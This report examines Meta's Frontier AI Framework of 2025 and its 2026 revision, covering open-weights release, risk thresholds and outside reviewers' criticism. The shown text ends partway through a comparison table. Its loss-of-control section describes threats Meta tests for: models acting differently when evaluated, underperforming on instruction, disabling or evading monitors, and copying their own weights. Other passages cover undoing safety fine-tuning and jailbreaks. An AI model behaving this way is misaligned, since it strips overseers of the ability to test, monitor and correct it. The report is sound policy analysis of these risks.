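# Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and its commitment to withhold dangerous models

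## Why Meta published a safety policy in February 2025

The Frontier AI Framework is the first policy from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for handling catastrophic risks from its most advanced AI models. Meta published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Framework covers only large-scale cyberattacks and scams, and chemical and biological weapons. It commits Meta not to release some models and, in the worst case, to stop building them.

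Several competitors had already published similar policies. Meta's promise to withhold dangerous models meant something different because the company had spent two years giving its models away and arguing that others should do the same.

### Open weights and frontier safety policies

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it see what users ask, block customers, and quickly change or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file instead. Anyone can then download it, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Meta had this problem with its first Llama model. In February 2023 it gave the model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about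 a week somebody had leaked the weights to the public.

Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests largely through fine-tuning, a late round of training on chosen examples, and a user who has the weights can run another round that undoes it. In the April 2024 podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem with Meta's chief executive, using the example of a future model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. "That's true," Zuckerberg answered, and he agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the protections. A company that sells access to a model can notice and patch such a problem after launch, but one that publishes the weights has to make the right decision before release.

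Meta calls its releases open source, though "open weights" is the more exact term. Zuckerberg told Patel that the Llama licence was very permissive but required the largest companies to talk to Meta before reselling the model.

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its most advanced models for catastrophic risk and for responding if a model fails. It typically names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says how the company will test for it and whether finding it will lead to tighter security, more safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first such policy to September 2023. Every policy METR studied in August 2024 used thresholds defined by capability. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a policy by the end of 2023,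 but Meta did not.

### Meta's case for giving models away

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time for commercial use as well as research. The dispute that followed has changed little since. As Fortune (2023) reported, supporters thought openness would bring transparency and prevent a few companies from controlling a powerful technology, while critics expected bad actors to use the tools. OpenAI, which had once published its research freely, was among the critics. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said in March that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

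Zuckerberg made the fullest case for open release in July 2024, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1 and its largest version, with 405 billion parameters. He expected open AI models to displace closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had displaced the closed versions of Unix developed by large companies. He argued that developers want to train a model on their own data, run it cheaply, keep sensitive information in house and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its terms. Meta wanted the same independence from its rivals, and since it did not sell access to models, publishing them cost it less than it would cost OpenAI or Google. On safety, he argued that many people can inspect an open model, and that institutions with more computing power could keep in check bad actors who had less. He also thought that closing American models would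 not keep them from China, because the weights fit on a thumb drive and China is good at espionage.

The claim about institutions and bad actors matters most to the argument about catastrophe, and Patel had challenged Zuckerberg on it three months earlier. Zuckerberg told him that one institution with an AI far stronger than everyone else's might be as dangerous as AI in everybody's hands. He compared the problem to computer security, where many people find the holes in open software and everyone gets the repair, so an attacker with a weaker AI tends to fail against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons were not like that. Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know whether everything worked that way. He said developers could leave some knowledge out of training, but a sufficiently bad actor with no other AI to balance them "could be a risk." This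 leaves a gap in the argument, because a software patch reaches millions of machines in days and nothing comparable exists for a pathogen.

Releasing Llama openly also made business sense. Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres through the Open Compute Project, and Zuckerberg told Patel that this had saved the company billions of dollars because the industry's supply chains standardised on them. If outsiders found ways to run Llama 10% more cheaply, Meta would again save billions. He also resented Apple's power to forbid features in Meta's phone apps and did not want to face the same restrictions in AI. The NZ Herald noted that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, had no large cloud business through which to sell AI, and compared its strategy to Google's with Android. By then people and companies had downloaded Llama models 300 million times.

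### What Zuckerberg said he might not release

None of this was a promise to open everything. In January 2024, when Zuckerberg announced that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, he wrote that the company would "open source it responsibly," as VentureBeat reported. "Responsibly" was vague, but he was more explicit in an interview with The Verge that month. He said Meta would lean towards open source for "as long as it makes sense and is the safe and responsible thing," as quoted in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI*.

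Zuckerberg told Patel in April: "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said he was strongly inclined to publish, but that if a model one day showed some qualitative change in what it could do and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't." When Patel asked what kind of change that would be, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product shows some bad behaviour, and that what mattered was "what things would we not be able to mitigate." The Framework, published ten months later, centres on much the same question.

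Zuckerberg's willingness to release a model also depended on whether doing so helped Meta. Patel asked whether the company would still give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop and that evaluators had found completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He added that Meta does not open-source its products, only the infrastructure underneath them. The decision would become "trickier" if the model itself became the product, but he did not think AI had reached that point.

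Throughout 2024, Meta would withhold a model if releasing it seemed irresponsible, and might withhold one if releasing it no longer made financial sense. The Framework puts only the safety condition in writing, so if Meta later keeps a model closed, readers will still need to ask which reason applied.

Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a framework like other labs', with a concrete finding that would be "a no go on the open source." Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk but did not offer to write such a framework. He thought everyday harms, such as fraud and violence, needed more work, and he guessed that this would stay true for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after.

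### The Seoul commitments

A month later Meta agreed to do so. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the same voluntary commitments. The other signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the two governments published, contains eight numbered commitments, and four of its requirements bear directly on Meta's later framework.

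- Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable." It would explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples, and an assessor should be able to tell whether a model had crossed one.
- It would describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including how it would secure weights that it had not released.
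- It would set out what it would do when a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could bring the risk back down.
- It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The third of these was a large promise for an open-weights developer. The text does not discuss open weights, but publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it, so Meta had in effect promised in Seoul to withhold models whose risk it could not control. It had until February 2025 to specify which risks counted, what the thresholds were, and who would judge.

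The commitments left that detail almost entirely to the companies. Each would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate," and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. No regulator would check the result and no penalty applied. In the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement but added that regulation would have to accompany it. In the same release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, talked about Llama 3, new open-source safety tools and the value of "democratizing access," but did not mention thresholds or halting development.

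*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Most companies that met it did so at the last moment. Google DeepMind issued a revised policy in the same week as Meta's, and G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month, according to a list METR (2025) compiled in March. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft.

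METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists no safety framework from several of the original signatories, namely Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a policy, ten of them from the original sixteen. Mistral, which like Meta had built its name on open weights, let the deadline pass. Meta could have done the same and faced nothing worse than criticism. It deserves some credit for publishing, though its public promise to do so by a set date explains the timing better than any new alarm about its own models. In the Framework, Meta states that the catastrophic outcomes it lists do not reflect what its models could then do.

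### The publication of 3 February 2025

Meta announced the Framework in a short newsroom post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). The post opened by linking the Framework to Meta's Seoul commitment, then argued for open source. "Open sourcing AI is not optional," Meta wrote, calling it essential to American leadership in innovation, economic growth and national security. The post then described the Framework as a process of identifying the catastrophes to prevent, working out how someone might use a model to cause them, and setting risk thresholds. Meta added that openness itself helps with safety, since outsiders can test a published model and report what they find.

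Meta had made an argument from national interest in November 2024, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024). It predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part, and argued that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. This argument is about which country's open models win, and it doesn't help decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. If openness really were "not optional," a policy for withholding models would make little sense unless Meta expected to withhold very few.

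The post's emphasis supports the same reading. Its prose never mentions stopping development or refusing to release a model. Instead, Meta wrote of keeping risks "within acceptable levels, including applying mitigations." The blunt commitments are in the Framework itself, where the trade press found them. IoT World Today ran the headline *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*.

The document is labeled "Version 1.1," which suggests an earlier version 1.0, but Meta's records show none. Meta (2025) calls it "the first iteration" of the Framework, and the change log in the April 2026 revision, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists 3 February 2025 as the "initial version." If a version 1.0 existed, it was probably an internal draft or a text that Meta corrected almost at once. No evidence suggests that Meta had a public policy on catastrophic risk before 3 February 2025.

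In the Framework, Meta rates a model "critical" if it would by itself make possible an essential step towards a catastrophe, and promises to stop developing such a model if the company cannot mitigate the risk. It rates a model "high" if the model would give someone significant help towards such a step, and promises not to release it unless mitigation first lowers the risk. Meta may release models below that level, and it says it intends to keep releasing models openly.

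## How the Framework decides whether a model is released

Meta starts sorting a model before training it. Staff compare the planned model with existing ones, both Meta's and its rivals', by expected abilities, intended uses, benefits and computing power. The closest matches form a "reference class", and staff track the new model against it throughout development. If they expect it to go well beyond any available model, they look for new dangers in advance. Meta is inconsistent about which models go through this process. The Framework's introduction covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary covers only those that exceed them, so a model that matched them might be exempt.

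### Six outcomes and four criteria

Meta looks for dangers through threat modelling, in which its own experts, and outside experts where Meta thinks it needs them, work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Version 1.1 of the Framework lists six catastrophic outcomes. The three cyber outcomes are an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams. The three chemical and biological outcomes are the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people.

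Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios for each outcome and published outlines that omit the individual steps. The chemical and biological scenarios mostly specify how skilled the attackers are, but the cyber scenarios don't, even though a tool that lets a beginner break into a company poses a different danger from one that speeds up an expert. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies the same gap in thresholds across the industry.

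An outcome had to meet all four of these criteria to enter the Framework:

- **Plausible.** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can yet bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools.
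- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or no feasible measure could prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

The first criterion is partly about convenience, since it excludes any danger that Meta cannot simulate, however bad it would be. In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, lists AI systems acting against human intentions as a third area that developers increasingly agree on, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The Forum adds that this risk has no precedent and no established method of assessment, which may be why Meta left it out. OpenAI used a similar set of criteria in its 2025 policy, drawing on Meta's, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025).

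Meta's Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, whereas most companies had built their policies around dangerous abilities. Meta chose outcomes because the same ability can serve good and bad ends, and it did not want to call a model dangerous just for having such an ability. For example, a model with expert knowledge of biology may help design drugs but still leave a would-be attacker far from a weapon. Meta also expects its list of catastrophes to stay relevant longer than any list of abilities.

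Meta also tests its models' abilities, so its approach differs less from other companies' than it seems to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically check first whether a model has a worrying ability and then whether they can deploy it safely. Meta sets its formal thresholds at the second stage. This placement is closer to what people care about, but it requires Meta to judge what an attacker would achieve with the model as well as what the model can do.

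### From the first tests to the decision

Meta begins testing on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. It looks for the "enabling capabilities" that each threat scenario requires, such as solving complex hacking exercises at a professional's level or PhD-level proficiency in a relevant science. If the model is too weak on these, Meta continues training and monitoring it. If the model has all of them, Meta investigates whether it could enable the whole scenario.

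The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, objected to the word "all" because a model that helped with one important step could then avoid further restrictions. The objection is only partly right, since a model can still be classed as high risk if it gives significant help, but it points to a weakness in the screening. Meta reasons that each scenario is an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so if a model cannot enable the scenario, an obstacle remains. This is true only if attackers cannot overcome that obstacle in some other way. A skilled group might manage that part without the model and use the model for something else.

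Meta may run an uplift study to separate high risk from moderate, comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such study, in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with search and programming tools. The researchers scored the plans on accuracy, detail and likely success, among other things, and found no significant uplift from the model.

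In the Framework's definition of an uplift study, the control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models." The study measures how much a new model adds to the AI that people already have, so a large effect is harder to show than if the control group had no AI.

Meta chooses tests to suit each model rather than using a fixed set. For cyber risks, it developed and published its own suite, to which *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) added tests of automated social engineering and autonomous attacks. Testers also try to give the model the tools a real attacker might add, and they may consider whether an attacker could afford the computing power or get into a laboratory. Meta followed much the same order with Llama 4 in April 2025. It first worked out which abilities an attacker would need, then built challenges to test for them in Llama 4 and its peers, according to Microsoft's catalogue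 page for the model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

The next step is mitigation. Meta's examples are fine-tuning, misuse filtering, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking access by location, and releasing in stages. Filters and access checks work only if whoever runs the model applies them, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. That person can also undo the fine-tuning.

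Meta usually repeats its tests near the end of training. Reviewers then assess the residual risk (what remains after mitigation), and a leadership team decides whether to release the model. Meta says this team can ask for more testing or information, require more mitigation, or approve the release. It does not list outright refusal, which would have to follow from the model's risk level.

Meta sets no numerical threshold for that level. It explains in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. This is a fair description of the science. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from records of how often components fail, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. A numerical threshold might suggest more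 precision than the evidence supports. Without one, though, an outsider cannot easily check whether uplift was "significant", and the people who decide are senior managers of the company that wants to release the model.

### The three risk levels

The table sets out the Framework's thresholds and the rules attached to them.

| Level | Test | Rule | Access and security | Required measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
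| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context. | Stop development | A small number of experts have access. Meta protects against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable." | Pause and investigate. Reduce risk to moderate as far as possible. Look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If some exist, add new threat scenarios and reassess the model. If none exist, keep seeking mitigations and do not resume development until adequate ones are available. |
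| High | The model provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario. | Do not release | A core research team has access. Meta protects against hacking and theft. | Reduce risk to moderate. |
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario. | Release | Security depends on the release strategy. | Mitigations depend on test results and the release strategy. |

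The Framework requires Meta to stop developing a model if its risk is critical. Meta can keep developing a high-risk model, but it can release a model to the public only if the risk is moderate.

The Framework leaves unclear whether "Do not release" bars Meta from offering a high-risk model to the public through its own products while keeping the weights. In the glossary, Meta defines release as publishing a model, sharing it with trusted partners, or "closed deployment", which includes running it inside Meta's own products. Under that definition, Meta could not use a high-risk model in the WhatsApp assistant. The table's restriction of access to a core research team supports this reading. Elsewhere in the Framework, however, Meta promises only not to release such a model "externally", and it describes separate tests for models that it does not plan to release externally.

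The security rule has a gap at the critical level, where a theft would do the most harm. This is the only level at which Meta limits its protection against theft to what is "commercially practicable." If adequate security cost too much, this wording would let Meta keep a critical model under weaker protection, and the rule does not require Meta to delete the model.

### Where the rules give way

To count as critical, a model must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model." The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still qualify if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, it would not. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also took the phrase as a comparison with rival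 models, though they found it unclear how Meta applies it in practice. In version 2, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute."

The choice of baseline affects every level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that lacks modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Anthropic's policy at the time used the AI of 2023 as a fixed baseline for its initial assessments, whereas Meta's baseline moves. The moving baseline applies even to Meta's list of catastrophes, because Meta reserves the right to remove an outcome that no longer meets its criteria, and an outcome that existing tools can bring about is no longer "net new."

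Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how this worked for a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, which Meta had already rated moderate in *CWM* (2025). Meta compared it with three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and its own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 competition hacking challenges, while the others solved 7 to 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. These results are weak in absolute terms, so the cyber rating depends little on the comparison. However, Meta acknowledged that it had not tested the model in a realistic corporate network.

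The choice of baseline matters more for the biology results. On a test of practical problems in virology, Code World Model scored 23.8%, slightly above the human expert score of 22%. The strongest of the other open models scored 40.7%. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk because it performed no better than models people could already download. A written test does not show that anyone could make a weapon, and Meta's rating may well be right. But if Meta had compared the model with people working without AI, it would have had to explain why expert-level scores did not matter. Meta also tied its tests to only four of the six outcomes, leaving out scams and novel biological weapons.

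One of the three comparison models was Meta's own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against justifying an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous open release, because each small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total grows.

A second way for Meta to avoid rating a model as critical is through the proposed use, because the rating applies only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context," and Meta chooses that context. In the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, written the day the Framework was published, AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development, either by narrowing the planned deployment or by pointing to safeguards so aggressive that they make the model much less useful.

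Meta can also change the test. Suppose a model enables a threat scenario, but attackers would still need something it cannot supply, such as restricted materials. Meta can add that remaining barrier to the Framework as a new threat scenario, and the model "can move to the High threshold". This is reasonable because the Framework is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a real barrier does prevent one. But Meta would be adding the scenario after finding that its model enabled the original one, and no outside body would have to agree that the barrier was real. The model would still be closed to the public at first, but Meta could resume developing it.

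Finally, Meta considers benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. This includes high-risk models, although the table rules out their release. Benefits are most likely to matter in borderline judgements about whether uplift is significant or a mitigation is adequate, where there is no numerical threshold. Williams and colleagues worried that considering benefits could make Meta more willing to accept weaker mitigations, and that rivals who use Meta's models as a baseline might then weaken theirs.

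### One cyber model in four situations

Suppose Meta trains a coding model and plans to publish its weights. Testers check whether it can carry out the first cyber scenario, a complete and automated intrusion into a well-protected company. The Framework has no worked example of this kind, so the results in all four cases are inferences from its wording.

In the first case, the model makes skilled attackers much faster but cannot finish an intrusion. It should count as high risk, and Meta should withhold it until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate, though development can continue. But the model might lack one of the enabling capabilities and so pass the initial screening. Meta would then have to notice the danger in some other way, perhaps because the model outperformed its reference class, and order an uplift study. If the experts decided the uplift was real but not significant, Meta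 could publish the weights.

If the model can complete the intrusion and nothing else available can, Meta must pause development and look for mitigations. If none works for an open release, the model is critical and development stops. Reclassification would be difficult because the cyber scenario nearly restates the catastrophe, which leaves few further barriers to find. There is much more room to reclassify a model in the case of biological weapons, where an attacker still has physical work to do after getting good advice.

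In the third case, a rival has already made an equally capable model public. The intrusion could happen without Meta's model, so that model does not *uniquely* enable it and is not critical. It also does not fit the definition of high risk, which excludes models that enable a threat scenario. If the control group in an uplift study can use the rival's model, Meta's may show no significant uplift, in which case it would be rated moderate and could be released. Two identical models would thus get opposite ratings depending on which came first.

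This result is partly defensible, since withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm when a similar one is already available. But the two models may not be equivalent. If the rival sells access through its own servers, it can still withdraw its model, an advantage over open weights that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* stresses. Williams and colleagues add that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage with two models than with one. Meta says it takes the deployment context into account, so a careful assessor could count all this against release, but the definitions do not require it.

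In the last case, no rival can match the model, and its safeguards hold while it runs on Meta's servers but fail once someone downloads the weights. If Meta plans an open release, the model is critical because Meta cannot mitigate the risk, and development must stop. If Meta instead proposes to offer the model only through its own products, the same safeguards may bring the risk down to moderate, and Meta would be free to launch it with the same weights. This may well be the right decision for public safety. It also means that, for any model Meta can control on its own servers, the promise to stop development would in practice amount to a promise to keep the weights private.

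That makes theft important, because a thief would get the model without its safeguards. Yet the table sets no minimum security standard for models rated moderate. Elsewhere, Meta promises only to consider its protections against unauthorised access when it evaluates such models.

Meta would also have to discover that the safeguards fail after download, which requires testers to retrain the model as an attacker would. Meta did not run such tests on Code World Model, whose weights it published. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and left the tests for future evaluations.

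## What outside reviewers found and what Meta changed in 2026

Reviewers began criticising the Framework on the day Meta published it, and by the end of 2025 two groups had compared it in detail with the policies of eleven other companies. Meta replaced the Framework in April 2026 with version 2, which deals with many of the criticisms but drops "stop development" and "do not release", the two phrases that had made the original notable.

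### How the Framework compared with other policies

In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' frontier safety policies on nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of the weights, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Meta's policy has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The other six each lack at least one. Four of the twelve companies set no conditions for halting development. METR checked only whether a policy contains each element, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one.

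Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on each criterion from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers read only the policies, not model cards or research papers. Two of them scored the policies first, and two others checked every score for consistency.

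Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%), whose policy SaferAI had helped write. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Dimension | Meta | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
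| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Meta did best on the criteria about what could go wrong. It had the highest score on risk modelling, 41%, because it had published threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome and most companies had published none. It also came first, with 75%, for describing in words the harms it would not tolerate. It scored 50% on the commitment to pause development, tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the highest score. Stelling and colleagues thought Meta's promise to stop was clear, but objected that the words "uniquely enable" made it depend on what other models could already do.

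Meta scored lower on the criteria covering what it would do about a dangerous model. It got 75% for stating who could have access to the weights at each risk level, but only 10% for describing the security measures that would keep everyone else out. Amazon scored 74% on those measures, which it described in nearly three pages that named encryption standards. Meta also scored 10% for its safeguards against misuse, because its framework required them to reduce risk to "moderate" but did not define how strong they must be. It ranked ninth of twelve in governance.

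The same document could earn both praise and low marks because Meta had described the dangers more concretely than its competitors but said much less about its own safeguards and decision-makers. The researchers chose an aspirational standard, and a score of 21% on it is slightly better than typical for the industry.

Reviewers who look beyond the policy itself have been harder on Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's policy one point above Google DeepMind's, but AI Lab Watch, which scores companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains, also rates Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the other reviewers also give credit for things like safety research and model cards.

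Their method also cannot detect a threshold that a company has set too high. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised this problem the day the Framework was published, writing that the bar for Meta's cyber outcomes seemed very high to him. He also found the listed mitigations unpromising. In his reading, the Framework meant that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights to itself and, if it sold access, would make the model reasonably resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its safeguards). The Center for AI Policy was more generous, calling Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" after the company's long campaign for open source.

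### Loss of control

The framework's most obvious omission was danger that does not begin with a malicious person. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta had ignored AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when experts expected them to be a major trend of 2025. By December, Meta and G42 were the only companies in METR's comparison whose policies covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Meta had published its criteria for including a risk but had not explained why loss of control did not meet them.

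Version 2 adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant influence on the real world. It focuses on two controls that would have to fail in many of the paths to disaster, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It does not try to list the disasters themselves, many of which Meta considers unforeseeable. Evaluation could fail because AI research speeds up until new abilities appear faster than staff can test them, or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

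Meta tests for these dangers in two stages. A model reaches the first checkpoint if it can do any of the following:

- consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- change its performance on selected tests when instructed to
- carry out a conflicting side task without doing its main task noticeably worse

Harder evaluations then test whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or can recognise when it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends without being caught. Meta also looks for a general acceleration in AI. It suggests that one sign would be models repeatedly mastering new benchmarks, in several fields, within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

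Some of the numbers are lenient. Meta's examples of acceptable behaviour are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misalignment in agents. If the second score is the rate of misbehaviour, as the ceiling implies, a model could misbehave in half of the trials and still pass. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and open to revision.

Other dangers remain outside the thresholds, and Meta lists them as subjects for further research: a model copying its own weights to another computer, people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI, nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI-controlled machinery such as drone swarms. For nuclear weapons, it at least gives the reason that attackers lack the materials more than the expertise.

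### Who decides and what Meta publishes

Under the Framework, an unnamed leadership team decided whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated risk executive at each company and found one documented in detail only at Anthropic and mentioned briefly at three others, not including Meta. Other high-risk industries use such executives, along with internal audit, to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

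In version 2, Meta names two responsible officials, so outsiders now know whom to hold accountable. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments and writes the reports, but works under the Chief AI Officer, who approves deployment. Meta gives no outside body a veto. It also promises a confidential channel for employees to report violations, with protection against retaliation. But every report eventually goes to the company's internal governance function and to the same two officials, who may be the people the employee is complaining about.

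The promise to publish evidence is probably the larger improvement. For each new frontier model it releases, whether openly or in its own products, Meta must now publish a preparedness report with the model's risk ratings, test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The report must include results for comparable models, describe how hard testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and explain any redactions as far as is safe. Meta also promises to publish a "model spec" describing how each model should behave, and to test whether the model follows it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that announced version 2, presents these reports as the way to show that the company is meeting its own standards.

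Version 2 does not require Meta to publish the report before the model, only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". In October 2026, Meta put the weights of Muse Spark Open online with results in a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon" (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). If outsiders find a serious error in that report, the weights will already be public.

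Version 2 also contains figures that the Framework lacked. In the cyber tests, testers give a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. A success rate of 75% or more in any one category triggers harder tests, and until those are finished Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and does not deploy it. This eases the Center for AI Policy's worry that Meta would look more closely only at a model with "all" the enabling capabilities. Stein-Perlman's objection still has some force, though, because one of Meta's examples of a high-risk result is a complete break-in to a corporate-scale network without setting off a single standard alarm. That is a demanding test for a level that is supposed to require only a substantial contribution.

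For biological weapons, Meta's example is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues had found no company with a proper numerical standard for its safeguards, and gave a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of one. Meta's example would allow jailbreaks to succeed on up to 60% of the questions. This is a low standard, though Meta says it may raise it for more capable models. Outsiders can at least see the standard and dispute it.

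Stelling and colleagues noticed that the Framework promised to stress-test safeguards only for models that Meta did not plan to release externally. Under version 2, if Meta is considering releasing a model with open weights, it must assume that an adversary can train the model further. Meta must also do such training itself to estimate how dangerous the model could become, which it had not done for Code World Model.

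### A less forgiving comparison with other AI

Reviewers had worried most consistently about the phrase "uniquely enable" and its comparison with rival models. In version 2, Meta mostly replaces it with "substantially contribute", which it defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". Two models can both be material factors in the same attack, so a dangerous model should count as high risk even when a similar one is already available.

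Meta also changed the "net new" criterion, under which advances in AI could have shortened the list of catastrophes. The test in version 2 is whether people could bring about the outcome "without access to general-purpose AI", so an attack that chatbots make possible stays on the list.

The old comparison remains in two places. "Uniquely enable" is still in one route to the critical rating, although Meta now defines it less strictly, as being "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. The control group in an uplift study also still has access to "existing AI models", and Meta does not say how it would reconcile a finding of little uplift with the new standard. The reform is substantial on paper, but its effect will depend on which comparison the testers choose.

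Meta also revised which models the policy covers. It now applies to any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models available, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous. It also applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, whatever its expected capability.

### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

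The table compares the rules in the two versions and gives the new tests.

| Level | The Framework, 2025 | Version 2, 2026 | Test in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed context. |
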